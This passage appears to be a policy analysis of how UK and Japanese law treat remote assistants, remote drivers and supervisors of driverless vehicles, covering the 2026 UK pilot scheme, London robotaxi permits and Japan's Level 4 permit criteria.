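The Department wrote that tasks in which remote staff assist the ADS, such as identifying objects or suggesting trajectories, "should not be safety critical". It said the ADS should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

The Law Commissions had been less reassuring. They did not directly answer whether the remote assistant's role was safety-critical, but warned that an assistant could still cause harm. Their example was an automated vehicle mounting the pavement to let an ambulance pass. In an earlier consultation, 70 of 124 respondents had said this should be allowed, and several respondents wanted a human to approve the manoeuvre. The Commissions thought the rules might well require assistants to use "their human skill and judgement". If human approval is required because a person may notice a pedestrian's intentions better than the software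 does, the approval is a safety measure.

They also imagined a regulator dealing with vehicles that responded badly to emergency vehicles. A company that was both ASDE and operator might solve the problem by improving the ADS, giving the vehicles better remote advice, or both. The advice in this example is a safety mitigation because it makes up for a weakness in the driving.

Suggesting a path looks like the easiest task to make non-critical, because the ADS can check the path before following it. Let *p* be the share of suggested paths that are dangerous, and *d* the share of those that the ADS detects and rejects. The share of suggestions that lead the vehicle along a dangerous path is

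*p*(1 − *d*).

In an example with invented figures, a fleet of 300 vehicles that each receive one suggestion a day would receive 109,500 a year. If 1% of suggestions were dangerous and the ADS rejected 90% of those, the vehicles would follow about 110 dangerous paths a year. If it rejected 99.9%, they would follow about one. Most dangerous paths would not end in a crash, but assistance becomes non-critical only when the ADS catches nearly every serious mistake, and a developer would have to prove that it does.

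The value of *d* depends on the kind of mistake. Sensors can detect that a suggested path runs into a barrier or over a kerb, but they may be much worse at recognising that a gap between cones leads into wet concrete, or that a worker is holding traffic at the other end of a single lane. An assistant who draws a path through the gap also implies that the gap is meant for traffic, and the ADS can check the path's shape without detecting that this is wrong.

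techUK preferred a design in which the vehicle proposes a solution and the human only confirms it. This does reduce the risk, since the ADS has already found the manoeuvre acceptable in other respects. But the agent in Austin who failed to recognise a loading school bus was also answering a request for confirmation. A yes-or-no question can be as critical as a drawn path if the vehicle has no other way to learn the answer.

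Elsewhere in its response, techUK described remote assistance as occasional and "safety-focused", and listed recovery after an emergency manoeuvre among its uses. It also suggested that the safety case include evidence of assistants' training and competence, and logs of their decisions. That is sensible, but a developer would have little need for such evidence if the assistants' work could not affect safety.

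The Department's phrase could mean that developers may not design vehicles to send assistants any question whose wrong answer could cause serious harm. This reading would fit a strict view of the self-driving test, but it would rule out some of the object identification the Department gave as an example. If the phrase only predicts what assistants will do, the Austin incident suggests that it is too optimistic. A regulator would do better to classify each task separately, because the same assistant may handle tasks with very different risks. Wrongly telling a vehicle that the road ahead is closed causes a detour at worst, while mistaking an object for an empty bag could cause serious harm.

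### Remote driving for recovery, rescue and routine stretches

Nobody disputes that remote driving is critical to safety, but no specific rules governed it when the Commissions wrote in 2022. They understood it to be lawful, even from another country, if the driver was licensed, fit to drive and had proper control and a full view of the road. Their own scheme did not cover vehicles driven entirely from a distance, and they urged the Department to consider whether the operator licence would suit such vehicles.

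In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to introduce an early ban on remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight with no safety driver on board, unless the company had obtained a special order based on a safety case. In the longer term, a new Act would set up a licensing scheme for these companies. It also advised against allowing people to drive British vehicles from abroad until international agreements made enforcement possible. Remote drivers would generally face the same criminal liability as other drivers, but not for faults beyond their control, such as a failed connection.

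In the Department's view, ministers could use the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* to regulate remote driving where it forms part of a no-user-in-charge journey and supports the automated feature. The call for evidence suggested three uses.

If the ADS develops a fault, a remote driver might move the vehicle at low speed, for example to the side of the road. This is mainly a service function, but it also shortens the time during which somebody could run into the vehicle. The operator has to weigh the risk of moving the vehicle against the risk of leaving it in place until a recovery crew arrives.

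A remote driver might also help to complete a trip, again at low speed, for example when the ADS cannot get past an unusual obstruction even with an assistant's advice. Passengers may be on board, and the vehicle is usually in no immediate danger, so the main reason for driving on is convenience, which has to justify the added risk.

The other suggestion was to use remote drivers routinely on roads outside the ADS's operating conditions. In the Department's example, a freight lorry drives itself on motorways and A-roads, and a remote driver takes it along smaller roads between the motorway and a logistics hub. The lorry's safety on those smaller roads depends on the remote driver throughout. The self-driving test does not cover these roads, because the vehicle only has to pass it in the places for which it is authorised.

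The Department specified "at low speeds" for recovery and for completing a trip, but not for routine stretches. Speed matters because a faster vehicle travels further during any delay on the link. If pictures and commands together add 0.3 seconds, a vehicle at 10 mph travels an extra 1.3 metres before it responds, and one at 40 mph travels an extra 5.4 metres, which is longer than most cars. This delay adds to the driver's reaction time. The Department also listed cyber-security, unreliable communications and the driver's limited awareness of the scene as risks.

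techUK took a narrower view of remote driving than the Department's list might suggest. It expected companies to use it only by exception, mainly for recovery, and to keep each intervention as short as possible. It did want some allowance for developers who use remote drivers as a step between having a safety driver on board and having none, while admitting that it is hard to prove this approach safe on public roads. The Road Haulage Association, which represents lorry operators, had gone further in its reply to the Commissions and argued that there must always be a driver in control to deal with emergencies.

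Insurers also wanted a clear boundary. In the 2021 responses, the Association of British Insurers and the research body Thatcham Research argued that the law should treat a vehicle as remotely driven if it needs a human to monitor it and intervene. The Department has since suggested that motor policies may need to cover remote human intervention. The law firm Slaughter and May expects fleet policies to include this cover.

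### Staffing the control room

The call for evidence left almost every staffing question open. The Department asked what training, health checks, qualifications and vetting assistants should have, whether to regulate their working hours, and what should determine how many vehicles one assistant may support at once. It did say that remote drivers would need at least a valid licence for the type of vehicle.

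The Law Commissions had looked at other control rooms for comparison. Air traffic controllers must have a half-hour break during or after every two-hour period. On the railways, relaying certain communications is "safety critical work", so employers must check that staff are fit for it and not too tired. If the Department decides that remote assistance is not safety critical, the case for similar protection will be weaker. That decision could affect how long assistants work without a break, and tired assistants are more likely to give the wrong answers that make the work dangerous.

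How many vehicles one person can support depends on how many need help at once. Suppose each of 300 vehicles needs help every two hours on average, and each request takes two minutes to handle. That is 150 requests an hour, enough to keep five assistants busy, so a company might put eight on shift. If a flash flood then leaves 100 vehicles needing help at the same moment, eight assistants would take 25 minutes to clear the 200 minutes of work, even if no other requests came in. To address this problem, the Commissions advised operators to staff for peak demand, caused by events such as floods, queues at petrol stations and protesters on motorways.

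A fixed legal ratio would not solve the problem on its own. One assistant for every 40 vehicles might be more than enough for shuttles on a quiet campus but too few for taxis in central London. A limit on waiting times would better reflect what passengers and other road users experience, but it would be a poor measure of the quality of the answers, and pressure to meet it could lead assistants to rush. The regulator would probably need evidence on both waiting times and the quality of answers.

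techUK opposed fixed external rules on training, hours and staffing. It argued that assistants are not equivalent to drivers, that the safety case should deal with these matters, and that extra qualifications would keep companies out of the market. Among insurers there was no common view when the Commissions consulted. The International Underwriting Association of London wanted a national standard or test for anyone becoming an operator, while AXA UK thought that certification could wait.

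The Commissions also declined to specify assistants' qualifications. Instead, operators would have to explain how they trained their staff and why this was safe, and regulators would scrutinise these claims and have the power to inspect control rooms. Inspection is important because the company that writes the staffing plan also saves money by employing fewer people. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety and the transport research body TRL pointed out in their joint response that a written safety management system is not enough unless the organisation puts it into practice.

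When the Commissions reported, German law required a "technical supervisor" with a suitable driving licence and an engineering or technician's qualification. The Commissions preferred to regulate the organisation rather than the individual, because safety may depend less on one person's skill than on whether the employer has paid for good screens and a reliable link. They also recommended no new criminal offence for assistants, fearing that employers' failings would go unnoticed while overworked staff took the blame.

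The Department expects some companies to contract out maintenance, data management or remote operations, so an operator might not employ the assistants itself. The Department asked what conditions should apply. The licence holder would keep the ultimate legal responsibility. techUK considered this enough and wanted the regulator to look only at whether the operator met its obligations. The Commissions had also wanted the operator to show how it would monitor the quality of its subcontractors' work. Their approach seems better suited to remote assistance, where poor answers may go unnoticed for months before one contributes to a crash.

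### Waiting for the regulations

The call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. In June, the Department for Transport's page for the call still showed no government response. When the call opened, the government had promised a further consultation in the second half of 2026, once it had drafted the new framework, according to GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework*. The Department opened a consultation in June 2026, but it covered the safety principles for vehicles, not the operator's duties. By early December there was no sign of the promised consultation on the wider framework, and the staffing questions remained unanswered.

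## The UK pilot scheme of 2026, before the licence exists

A company can get permission to run vehicles without a driver in Great Britain before the operator licence exists. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), published on 31 March, is guidance on how to get that permission under older laws and the small part of the 2024 Act already in force. The guidance is not law, so its requirements bind a company only when officials attach them as conditions to a particular permission.

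According to *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from a Department official to the London Assembly, a trial must always have a competent person with the right driving licence who is "ready, able, and willing" to take control. A pilot has no such person. The scheme excludes any vehicle that needs a safety driver while the ADS is engaged, either to control the vehicle or to monitor it with a view to "immediate and safety-critical intervention" in its driving. As under the self-driving test in the 2024 Act, moving the safety driver to a control room would not seem to make the vehicle qualify. Unlike that test, the exclusion covers monitoring only where the intervention would be "safety-critical", so an attendant who watches the cabin in case a passenger collapses is less likely to count as a safety driver.

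### The permissions a pilot needs

| Permission | Legal basis | Who assesses it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle special order | Section 44, Road Traffic Act 1988 | Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) | Exempts particular vehicles from rules they cannot meet, subject to conditions |
| Listing as self-driving | Section 1, Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 | VCA, which makes a recommendation to the Secretary of State | Recognises that the vehicle can safely and lawfully drive itself in some circumstances |
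| Automated passenger services permit | Part 5, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) | Lifts taxi, private hire and bus law from the service |

Listing under the 2018 Act takes the place of an authorisation under the 2024 Act, which ministers cannot yet grant. The test for listing is whether a vehicle needs monitoring, so a company can have staff watch its vehicles as a precaution without endangering the listing. The 2018 Act's rules on insurers' liability also apply to listed vehicles.

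Every vehicle must also be registered, which normally requires an approval certificate. The Department expects that vehicles designed only for self-driving, with no driver's seat or manual controls, are unlikely to get a certificate under current rules. So early pilots will probably use cars with steering wheels. This helps remote operators, because someone can go to the car and drive it away when their advice fails.

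Only passenger services need the permit. Companies have been able to apply since regulations came into force on 15 May 2026. The regulations cover procedure, such as how the DVSA may vary or withdraw a permit, and contain no staffing duties. Until the 2024 Act is fully in force, a permit is likely to last no more than 12 to 18 months. The DVSA cannot grant one for a taxi-like service without the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL).

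A driverless delivery van needs the special order and the listing but not the permit, so TfL has no veto over it. The news article *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* called this a potential loophole. Before granting a permit, the DVSA must also consult the police and any other emergency services that the passenger service would substantially affect. For a delivery pilot, which needs no permit, the Department only expects the applicant to involve them when it writes its incident plan.

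### Why an empty driver's seat needs an exemption

Regulation 107 of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986 is the main obstacle to driverless taxis. Broadly, it forbids leaving a motor vehicle on a road without a licensed driver in attendance unless the engine is off and the parking brake is on. A driverless taxi moving through traffic meets neither condition and has no licensed driver in it.

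The Department expects a pilot to breach regulation 107 and invites applicants to seek an exemption. A company could argue instead that a licensed employee watching a screen is attending the vehicle, but the Department does not rely on this argument. If it did, a journey might become unlawful whenever that employee left the desk. With an exemption, whether the journey is lawful depends on the conditions in the special order, which may or may not require somebody to be at the desk.

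Applicants must identify the rule they cannot meet, explain why, and describe the alternative measures that will keep the vehicle and its operation safe. For regulation 107, the Department for Transport sets out these measures in four tables, covering the vehicle, the safety case, the safety management system and the operator. A company would need both excellent software and a competent control room to qualify.

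### What the vehicle must do alone

Under the vehicle table, the ADS must perform the whole driving task "safely and lawfully, without being controlled or monitored by an individual", and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Assessors audit the developer's processes, review the safety case and then run spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. They base much of this assessment on the draft United Nations regulation on ADS.

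The safety case in the guidance covers only the ADS. The control room's procedures fall under a separate assessment of the organisation that runs the vehicles. That assessment covers the organisation's safety policy, risk management, assurance and performance monitoring.

### What the operator must show

The pilot "operator" is whoever runs the vehicles. It holds no operator licence because none exists yet. Its main duty is to have effective systems to "detect and respond to problems" with the ADS and the vehicle during journeys. This closely resembles the duty that section 12 of the 2024 Act sets as an aim for the future licence.

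Officials check this by first reading the operator's policies and procedures, including its plans for system failures, and then visiting the site to see staff put them into practice. The visit can expose problems that the documents don't show. For example, the operator may promise in writing that someone will answer every alert within a minute, when the only person on duty is already on the phone to a passenger.

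The operator must also be able to detect and respond to problems with passengers and loads, and must demonstrate how it monitors them, including any equipment in the vehicle. It has no duty to watch the road ahead.

Neither requirement specifies whether a person or software does the monitoring. The Department's guidance on physical security suggests alarms for when the operations centre is "unmanned", so it evidently did not assume that somebody is always in the room, though it may have been thinking of hours when no vehicles are running.

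The other operator requirements cover maintenance and software checks, insurance, cyber-security and incident management. They also apply to contractors who perform any of the operator's functions. For passenger services, the permit holder remains responsible, must explain how it will monitor its contractors, and may need to have its permit varied if the arrangements change materially. The Department may also do its own checks on whether a contractor is suitable. This approach is closer to what the Law Commissions recommended than to what techUK wanted.

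### "Limited to advice only"

The Department allows remote assistance in a pilot, but the operator must show, through documents and a practical assessment, that it is "limited to advice only". The ADS must remain in charge of the driving, so a staff member who steers the vehicle round an obstruction while the ADS is engaged would break the rule. The guidance is less clear on whether staff may drive a vehicle remotely after the ADS has switched off, for instance to move it out of a junction. Applicants must plan for the "emergency movement" of a vehicle, even a damaged one, but the Department does not specify whether the person moving it may do so remotely.

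Restricting remote staff to advice determines who carries out the manoeuvre, but the advice can still be wrong. In Austin, an agent wrongly told a Waymo that no school bus was loading. The agent had only given advice, so would have complied with this restriction.

The Department's evidence requirements suggest it knows that an assistant's advice can affect safety. Applicants must supply response plans, data on the connection's delay, capacity and coverage, fallback procedures, tests of the whole system, and assurance of "functional safety" (protection against dangerous malfunctions). Few of these would matter much if the assistant could cause nothing worse than a detour. The requirements fit poorly with the Department's statement, in its call for evidence three months earlier, that assistance should not be safety critical.

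Delay matters less for remote advice than for remote driving, but it still matters. If the picture on the screen is two seconds old, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second has moved 2.8 metres, most of the width of a traffic lane. The assistant may therefore approve a path that is no longer clear. The ADS should detect the pedestrian and keep the vehicle stationary despite the approval, and an assessor can test whether it does.

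In a coverage dead spot, the vehicle gets no answer from its remote operator, so it must be able to wait or stop safely without one. An applicant should know where on its routes this could happen and what would be behind the vehicle when it did. A two-minute wait that is a nuisance in a residential street could be dangerous beyond the crest of a hill on a fast road.

### The BSI documents

Applicants may support this evidence with two guides from BSI, the British standards body. BSI Flex 1886 covers the system aspects of remote operation, and BSI Flex 1887 covers human factors, meaning the abilities and limits of the people who do the work. Both are useful because remote assistance can fail if the link is slow or drops, or if the assistant is tired or cannot make out what is on the screen.

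The Department refers to Flex 1886 and Flex 1887 for two of the operator requirements. For detecting and responding to problems, it cites clauses 8.7, 9.5 and 11.3.2 of Flex 1886 and clauses 6.2, 7.2 and 8.3 of Flex 1887. For remote assistance, it cites clauses 5, 9 and 10 of Flex 1886 and clauses 6.1, 7.1 and 8.2 of Flex 1887. The Department uses different clauses on human factors for each requirement, which implies that noticing a fault and advising a vehicle make different demands on staff, even when the same person does both.

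Neither guide is compulsory. The Department lists both as best practice that "may be used" to demonstrate compliance, along with the international standard ISO 7856 and a best-practice document on remote assistance from AVSC, an American industry consortium. An applicant can also propose another form of assessment if it explains why the listed one is unsuitable and how its own is equivalent. This flexibility suits a pilot, but it will make operators harder to compare, since they may measure their assistants' performance differently.

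### Remote staff as a source of danger

In its security sections, the Department considers deliberate wrongdoing by remote staff. It wants a risk assessment for every role in the operations centre, depot and customer support centre. Factors include whether the person can advise on the vehicle's path, set its destination, control its functions, or override its safety systems, including those of the ADS.

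The last two powers go well beyond advice. The Department may be trying to cover every possible job, or may have engineers in mind rather than assistants. But it also mentions possible extra requirements for remote operators whose role allows "a very high degree of individual influence" over the vehicle. A pilot that limited assistants to advice should have few such roles, so an assessor who found several would have reason to ask what they were for.

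The Department also suggests evidence on the staffing questions its call for evidence had left open, including training, fatigue management, suitable working hours, criminal record checks and, where relevant, a UK driving licence. A UK-registered doctor should assess employees' fitness for roles in which health affects safe operation. This could be awkward for a company supporting British vehicles from Michigan, though the guidance does not prohibit overseas centres. It suggests only that companies provide evidence that staff work from an appropriate location, including a policy on working from home.

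The pilot scheme sets no limit on the number of vehicles per person. Organisations seeking higher-risk deployments should provide more detailed security evidence, and fleet size is one factor that can raise the risk. A company expanding from ten vehicles to 200 might therefore have to provide more evidence that its staff are trustworthy, but no rule covers whether it has enough staff.

### How far a pilot can count on the remote person

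The exemption from regulation 107 depends on both the vehicle and the operator, and strength in one cannot make up for a failure in the other. If the ADS misses cyclists at dusk, the application fails even with an alert control room, because the vehicle has to drive safely unmonitored. An application also fails if the control room never answers, however well the vehicle drives. In that sense the Department does rely on remote staff for safety, but only for what the driving requirements don't cover.

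Most of what they leave over comes after a stop. Let *n* be the number of times per million miles that a vehicle stops in a live lane and cannot move on, *h* the chance per minute that another vehicle runs into it, and *t* the average number of minutes until somebody clears it. When the chance of a collision is small, the expected number of these collisions per million miles is about

*nht*.

With invented figures of 20 stops, a 0.05% chance per minute and a 30-minute wait, the result is 0.3. If the operator cuts the wait to ten minutes, it falls to 0.1. Better software could also lower it to about 0.1 by reducing the stops to about seven.

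The recovery crew in this example is a safety mitigation. The guidance does not settle whether a developer may use the shorter wait to show that the ADS is free from "unreasonable risk". One could argue that the ADS should meet that standard without help, because the risk comes from the ADS stopping there. On the other hand, no vehicle can move itself off the road after a total failure, so any estimate of the danger has to assume some waiting time.

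Officials could make the developer's assumed waiting time a condition of the special order, following the model that the Law Commissions recommended for the licence. A breach could then lead to action, including revocation of the order. The guidance does not prevent this, because the order carries conditions tailored to each deployment, but nothing ensures that it happens. The control room's inspectors would need to learn which commitments in the safety case the vehicle's safety depends on, and the people who review it would have to tell them.

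### After something goes wrong

An operator's incident management plan has to cover how it will detect an incident and how the emergency services can contact it. The plan should explain how first responders can get into the vehicle, stop it from moving and secure it. It should also give them the information they need to free trapped passengers, including details of the electrical system, and cover how passengers will complete their journeys.

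These are mostly accountable service functions, and onward travel clearly is one. But confirming by phone that a damaged car is immobilised is safety-critical work, even though the journey is over, because a firefighter working beside the car is in danger if it pulls away.

Passenger services need further plans for safeguarding, evacuation and disruptive behaviour. Passengers must have a way to get remote support, and the cabin must have safeguards such as CCTV. General help for passengers may fall under the permit and not the special order, but a company that holds both has to show only once that it meets any overlapping requirements. The pilot therefore reduces the risk that neither set of rules covers help for a frightened passenger, at least where one company runs the whole service.

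Under the special order, operators must also give initial notification of a safety-relevant occurrence within 24 hours of learning of it, and submit a fuller report within 30 days. For cyber-security incidents, the initial deadline is 72 hours. Officials will decide case by case which occurrences count as safety-relevant, but they will include collisions and traffic infractions. Operators must also submit periodic reports at intervals that suit the pilot.

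Under the passenger permit's own rules, the permit holder must report critical incidents within 24 hours, including collisions, injuries that need medical attention, vehicle fires and safeguarding incidents. It must report non-critical incidents "without unreasonable delay". These include traffic offences and any failure to achieve a "minimum risk condition" (a failed safe stop). A failed stop is critical if it could reasonably have led to a collision, but the permit holder makes the initial judgement. It would be better to require reports of all failed stops within 24 hours during a pilot, because each one is rare and informative.

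Both 24-hour periods start when the company knows about the incident. A company that is poor at detecting problems therefore gets more time, and an assistant's wrong answer might never start the period if it caused no harm and nobody reviewed it. Neither list of examples includes wrong answers as a separate category. The Department intends to study the role of remote assistance in supporting safe operation, and that study would benefit from data on the number of requests and the share answered wrongly, whether or not an incident followed.

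### London's robotaxis still have drivers

The service that Uber and Wayve opened to paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 relied on none of these arrangements. TfL had granted private hire licences for up to 15 Ford Mustang Mach-Es, operated by Wayve, for a one-year trial, according to the trade news site TaxiPoint. Kersley (2026) reported in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* that the Uber app had 12 of the cars at launch, alongside 45,000 other licensed drivers. Popa explained that private hire law requires the driver to stay in the seat, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. The cars still had licensed drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

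Progress on permits has been slow. In July, techUK said several of its members were actively preparing to deploy in London. Wright (2026) reports in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that none of the three prospective London operators had formally applied to the DVSA by mid-October. The three were Wayve with Uber, Waymo, and the Lyft-owned platform Freenow with Baidu.

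There may still be activity under the scheme, because applications for special orders go to the VCA and a delivery company would have no reason to approach the DVSA for a permit. But as of October, none of the three had had a control room assessed for a passenger permit, so there was no British passenger service from which to judge how strictly officials would interpret "advice only" or what response times they would accept.

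### Ambulances, and who can set conditions

The London Assembly Transport Committee's October 2026 report gives some idea of what remote staff would face. In the foreword, the committee's chair, Caroline Russell, reported "disjointed interactions with emergency services", hesitant vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres. She did not mention remote staff there, but an ambulance crew stuck behind a hesitant vehicle with nobody in it can ring only the control room. When TfL decides whether to consent to a service, the committee wants it to require clear plans for dealing with the emergency services efficiently.

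Wolmar (2026) reports in *London is the big test for driverless cars* that the former head of San Francisco's transport agency told the committee of numerous problems between driverless cars and emergency vehicles, and that London had already had an incident involving ambulances. Wolmar is a long-standing sceptic and gives no details of the London incident. The vehicles on test in London then had safety drivers, so the incident is weak evidence about remote staff. If anything, it suggests that a person in the driving seat cannot always prevent the problem.

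The government had begun work on this before the report. Officials regularly meet national bodies representing police, ambulance and fire chiefs, according to Lightwood's April 2026 written answer to Parliament, *Driverless Vehicles*. National procedures would help crews who cross local boundaries and cannot learn a different routine for every company, but would not by themselves ensure that a particular control room answers the phone.

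TfL is in a weak position to ensure it. Wright reported that its strategy director, Christine Calderato, had told the committee TfL could not put conditions on a permit and would have no further role once the vehicles were on the street. The committee wants TfL to be given the power to issue permits. Connick defended the present division, in which the DVSA applies the same safety standards across the country and local authorities consider local effects, and wrote that the government had no plans to change it. If TfL wants vehicles to clear the way for an ambulance within, say, two minutes, it can negotiate for that before consenting, but it would need the DVSA to make the limit a permit condition and enforce it.

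## Japan's permit for driverless services and the supervisor's duties

In 2022, Japanese lawmakers created a permit for specified automated operation (*tokutei jidō unkō*), the legal term for running a Level 4 vehicle on a road without a driver. They also created the role of supervisor (*tokutei jidō unkō shuninsha*), an individual whom the permit holder, usually a company, designates. If a driverless vehicle ends its operation on the road and an ambulance comes up behind it, the Road Traffic Act requires the supervisor to keep the vehicle from blocking the way.

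The fullest official explanation of the permit is 鹿児島県警察's *特定自動運行に係る許可制度に関する解釈及び運用上の留意事項について* (2023), a notice that the Kagoshima Prefectural Police sent to its own departments in May of that year. It covers only one prefecture, but other forces probably interpret the Act similarly. The minutes of a government working group, 規制改革推進会議's *地域活性化・人手不足対応ワーキング・グループ（第10回）議事録* (2026), record a National Police Agency official saying in May 2026 that prefectural forces bring doubtful cases to the agency so that all forces handle such cases consistently.

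The scheme's main features have not changed since then. Naritomi's (成富, 2025) December 2025 slides from the National Police Agency, *自動運転の実現に向けた警察の取組について*, give the same five permit criteria and main duties. *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (デジタル社会推進会議, 2026), the government's plan for new transport services, describes the same arrangements for placing supervisors and reports 12 permits up to May 2026.

### Dividing up the driver's duties

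Japan's first legislation on automated driving, passed in 2019, covered Level 3. A Level 3 user has to be ready to take over, so the Act treated using the system as a form of driving and left the user with a driver's duties. Level 4 doesn't require anyone to be ready to take over, so there is no equivalent user to hold those duties.

The Kagoshima police explain the 2022 amendment by noting that an ADS replaces a driver's ability to perceive, predict, judge and operate the controls, but a driver has legal duties beyond these. Some do not involve operating the vehicle, such as dealing with the aftermath of a crash under Article 72. Others require responding to particular circumstances on the spot, such as following an officer's traffic directions under Article 6 or giving way to an emergency vehicle under Article 40. The police consider these too difficult for an ADS alone with current technology.

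The amendment therefore split the duties between the ADS and people. For duties an ADS can fulfil, the Act relies on the operator using one that meets national vehicle safety standards. It obliges people to provide an equivalent response for the rest. Before a service starts, the authorities examine its arrangements for providing that response, which is the purpose of the permit.

The reason for giving people a duty affects how long they are likely to keep it. Better driving software would reduce crashes, but someone would still have to report those that happened. People have the duty to give way to ambulances only because the technology is not yet good enough, so lawmakers could later leave it to the ADS and still follow the amendment's reasoning.

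The split also assumes that software can follow the traffic rules assigned to it. In *自動運転における道路交通法の解釈に関する警察の取組* (2026), the National Police Agency (警察庁) rejects special rules for automated vehicles and offers to interpret the existing ones when developers are unsure. One developer asked about a queue for a right-turn lane that stretched back over a striped area of road, where a vehicle that kept off the stripes would have to cut in. The agency answered that the Road Traffic Act does not forbid driving on the stripes, so a developer may allow it there, but that vehicles should keep off them when they can.

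Developers had raised about 80 such cases by May 2026. At the working group, the software company TIER IV described a junction near Shiojiri station where the legal way to turn left is to keep close to the left-hand edge. Its vehicle must then change lanes twice almost immediately to turn right into the station. Local drivers cut straight across, so they don't expect this manoeuvre, and TIER IV fears it could cause crashes. Vehicle approval can establish that an ADS follows the rules, but following them may not be the safest way to drive at a junction like this one.

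### When a remote person becomes the driver

The Act's definition of specified automated operation requires an ADS that can stop the vehicle immediately, automatically and safely if the vehicle becomes defective or no longer meets its operating conditions. The operator must also use the ADS within those conditions and on a road as the Act defines it, so a shuttle confined to private land may need no permit.

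The human part excludes any journey on which somebody operates the vehicle's devices in response to the road, the traffic and the state of the vehicle. The Kagoshima police read this to include anyone whose role is to operate the steering or brakes when necessary, even if the ADS is driving well and they never touch anything. The person may be in the vehicle or somewhere else. A journey with such a person counts as driving under the law, and that person has all of a driver's duties.

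Under Japanese law, a control-room worker who watches one vehicle and brakes whenever a hazard appears would therefore be a remote driver. A vehicle that needs such a worker also fails the UK self-driving test, but the two laws may differ when the vehicle could drive safely without one. The UK test depends on what the vehicle can do, whereas the Japanese definition depends on what people are assigned to do during the journey. If a company assigns a remote employee to brake in emergencies purely as a precaution, the employee seems to become a driver and the journey seems to fall outside Japan's permit scheme.

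The supervisor must still be able to end the operation. The Kagoshima police want a control for this within easy reach of a remote supervisor, who must use it if the monitoring equipment stops working properly. Having the control cannot be enough to make someone a driver, or no remote service could qualify. Whether a supervisor counts as a driver seems to depend on why they are there. Ending a trip because the video feed has failed is a response to an equipment fault, while ending it because a child has run into the road is a response to traffic. The police do not discuss a supervisor who happens to see the child and presses the button, and it would be perverse if one such intervention made the supervisor a driver. But a company that planned for supervisors to do this routinely would be giving them a driver's role.

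Remote assistance is also hard to classify, because an assistant who answers a question operates no device. In the year to March 2026, the National Police Agency studied vehicles that get stuck on public roads. According to the government's plan, it examined the "conditions and limits" of remote support, which it defined as information or advice from a person elsewhere that lets the operation continue when the ADS cannot work out its next move. Under that definition, a vehicle can receive advice and remain in specified automated operation. The agency's search for limits suggests it thinks some advice could go too far, perhaps when a person in effect decides each movement. The plan records that the agency settled the general direction of its thinking, but it does not set out the limits.

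### The permit holder, the supervisor and the on-site responder

The permit holder runs the service and must follow the plan the authorities approved. It trains everyone involved, designates the people who carry out the legal duties, and displays the words "in automated operation" on the front and back of the vehicle. The sign must switch on and off with the ADS, so a permanent sticker does not meet the requirement.

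For every vehicle in operation, the permit holder must either put a supervisor on board or station one at a control site with remote-monitoring equipment. The Act does not require every supervisor to hold a driving licence, but the police expect one if the supervisor will drive the vehicle under the plan after its operation ends.

If the supervisor works remotely, the permit holder must also designate an on-site responder (*genba sochi gyōmu jisshisha*), whom the supervisor sends to the scene of a crash. A service with the supervisor on board needs no responder, because the supervisor is already there. The law sets no qualifications for responders, but the police check that the company's proposed responders could do the work, which includes clearing wreckage and spilled loads.

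The permit holder can use contractors for both roles and choose people from a rota. In that case, the Kagoshima police instruct officials to require, as a condition of the permit, records of who was on duty and when. The records matter because the Act gives duties to "the supervisor", and a company with 20 people on its rota could otherwise struggle to show who that was.

The training must cover the relevant law, the operation plan, the procedures each person has to follow and the equipment they will use. Supervisors must also learn the specifications of the ADS. Officials check who will teach the course and whether it is long and frequent enough, but the law sets no minimum number of hours.

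### The operation plan and the five criteria

Applications go to the prefectural public safety commission, which oversees the local police. A route that crosses into another prefecture needs a permit from each prefecture's commission. The application includes an operation plan covering the vehicles, route, timetable, passengers or goods, weather limits, control site, training, staffing and emergency procedures.

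The plan has to be precise. The Kagoshima police would accept "hourly from 9 am to 5 pm on weekdays, except public holidays" but not "daytime", and would reject "bad weather" as a description of when the service will not run. For each human duty, the applicant should describe the equipment, the number of people, where they wait and what they will do. These requirements were demanding for new applicants. Review and related procedures used to take about 11 months, according to the transport ministry (国土交通省) in *審査に必要な手続の透明性・公平性を確保するための取組* (2024). The package set out measures to shorten them, including clearer guidance on what applicants must write and what reviewers look for.

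The commission can grant a permit only if the plan meets five criteria:

1. The vehicle is capable of specified automated operation.
2. The planned service stays within the operating conditions of the ADS.
3. The permit holder and its staff can be expected to carry out their legal duties smoothly and reliably.
4. The service is unlikely to obstruct other traffic significantly, either while it runs or after an operation ends on the road.
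5. The service carries people or goods and benefits local residents.

The first two criteria mostly concern technology, and the commission must ask the transport minister or a regional transport bureau for an opinion on them. Under the second, officials compare the plan with the operating conditions attached to the ADS. If the ADS needs a magnetic guide in the road surface, for example, the route cannot include a street without one. A company does not breach this criterion if a sudden storm takes the vehicle outside those conditions, because officials are judging what the company plans to do.

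The third criterion makes the permit depend on people as well as the vehicle. A commission should refuse a permit if nobody could reach a crash on the service's route, even if the vehicle drives perfectly. The UK pilot scheme also does not let a good vehicle make up for a poor control room, but in Japan the Act itself contains this rule.

Officials accept some obstruction under the fourth criterion. For safety, a shuttle may run well below the speed limit if other road users could reasonably tolerate it. A vehicle that makes emergency stops very often, or stays in the road for a long time afterwards, would not qualify.

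The fifth criterion exists because even an approved service may hold up traffic to some extent. The Kagoshima police reason that residents who put up with the delay should get something in return, such as a way to travel or visiting medical care. An applicant can point to support from the local authority or to passenger numbers from an earlier trial. The commission must consult the mayor of each municipality on the route about this criterion, but it may grant a permit over a mayor's objection. Transport for London has more power than these mayors because it can veto taxi-like services.

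The commission may also, but need not, consult the prefectural governor, the road manager, academics, residents' associations or chambers of commerce. The road manager's opinion matters most where the ADS depends on something built into the road, because the permit holder has to be told before it is dug up.

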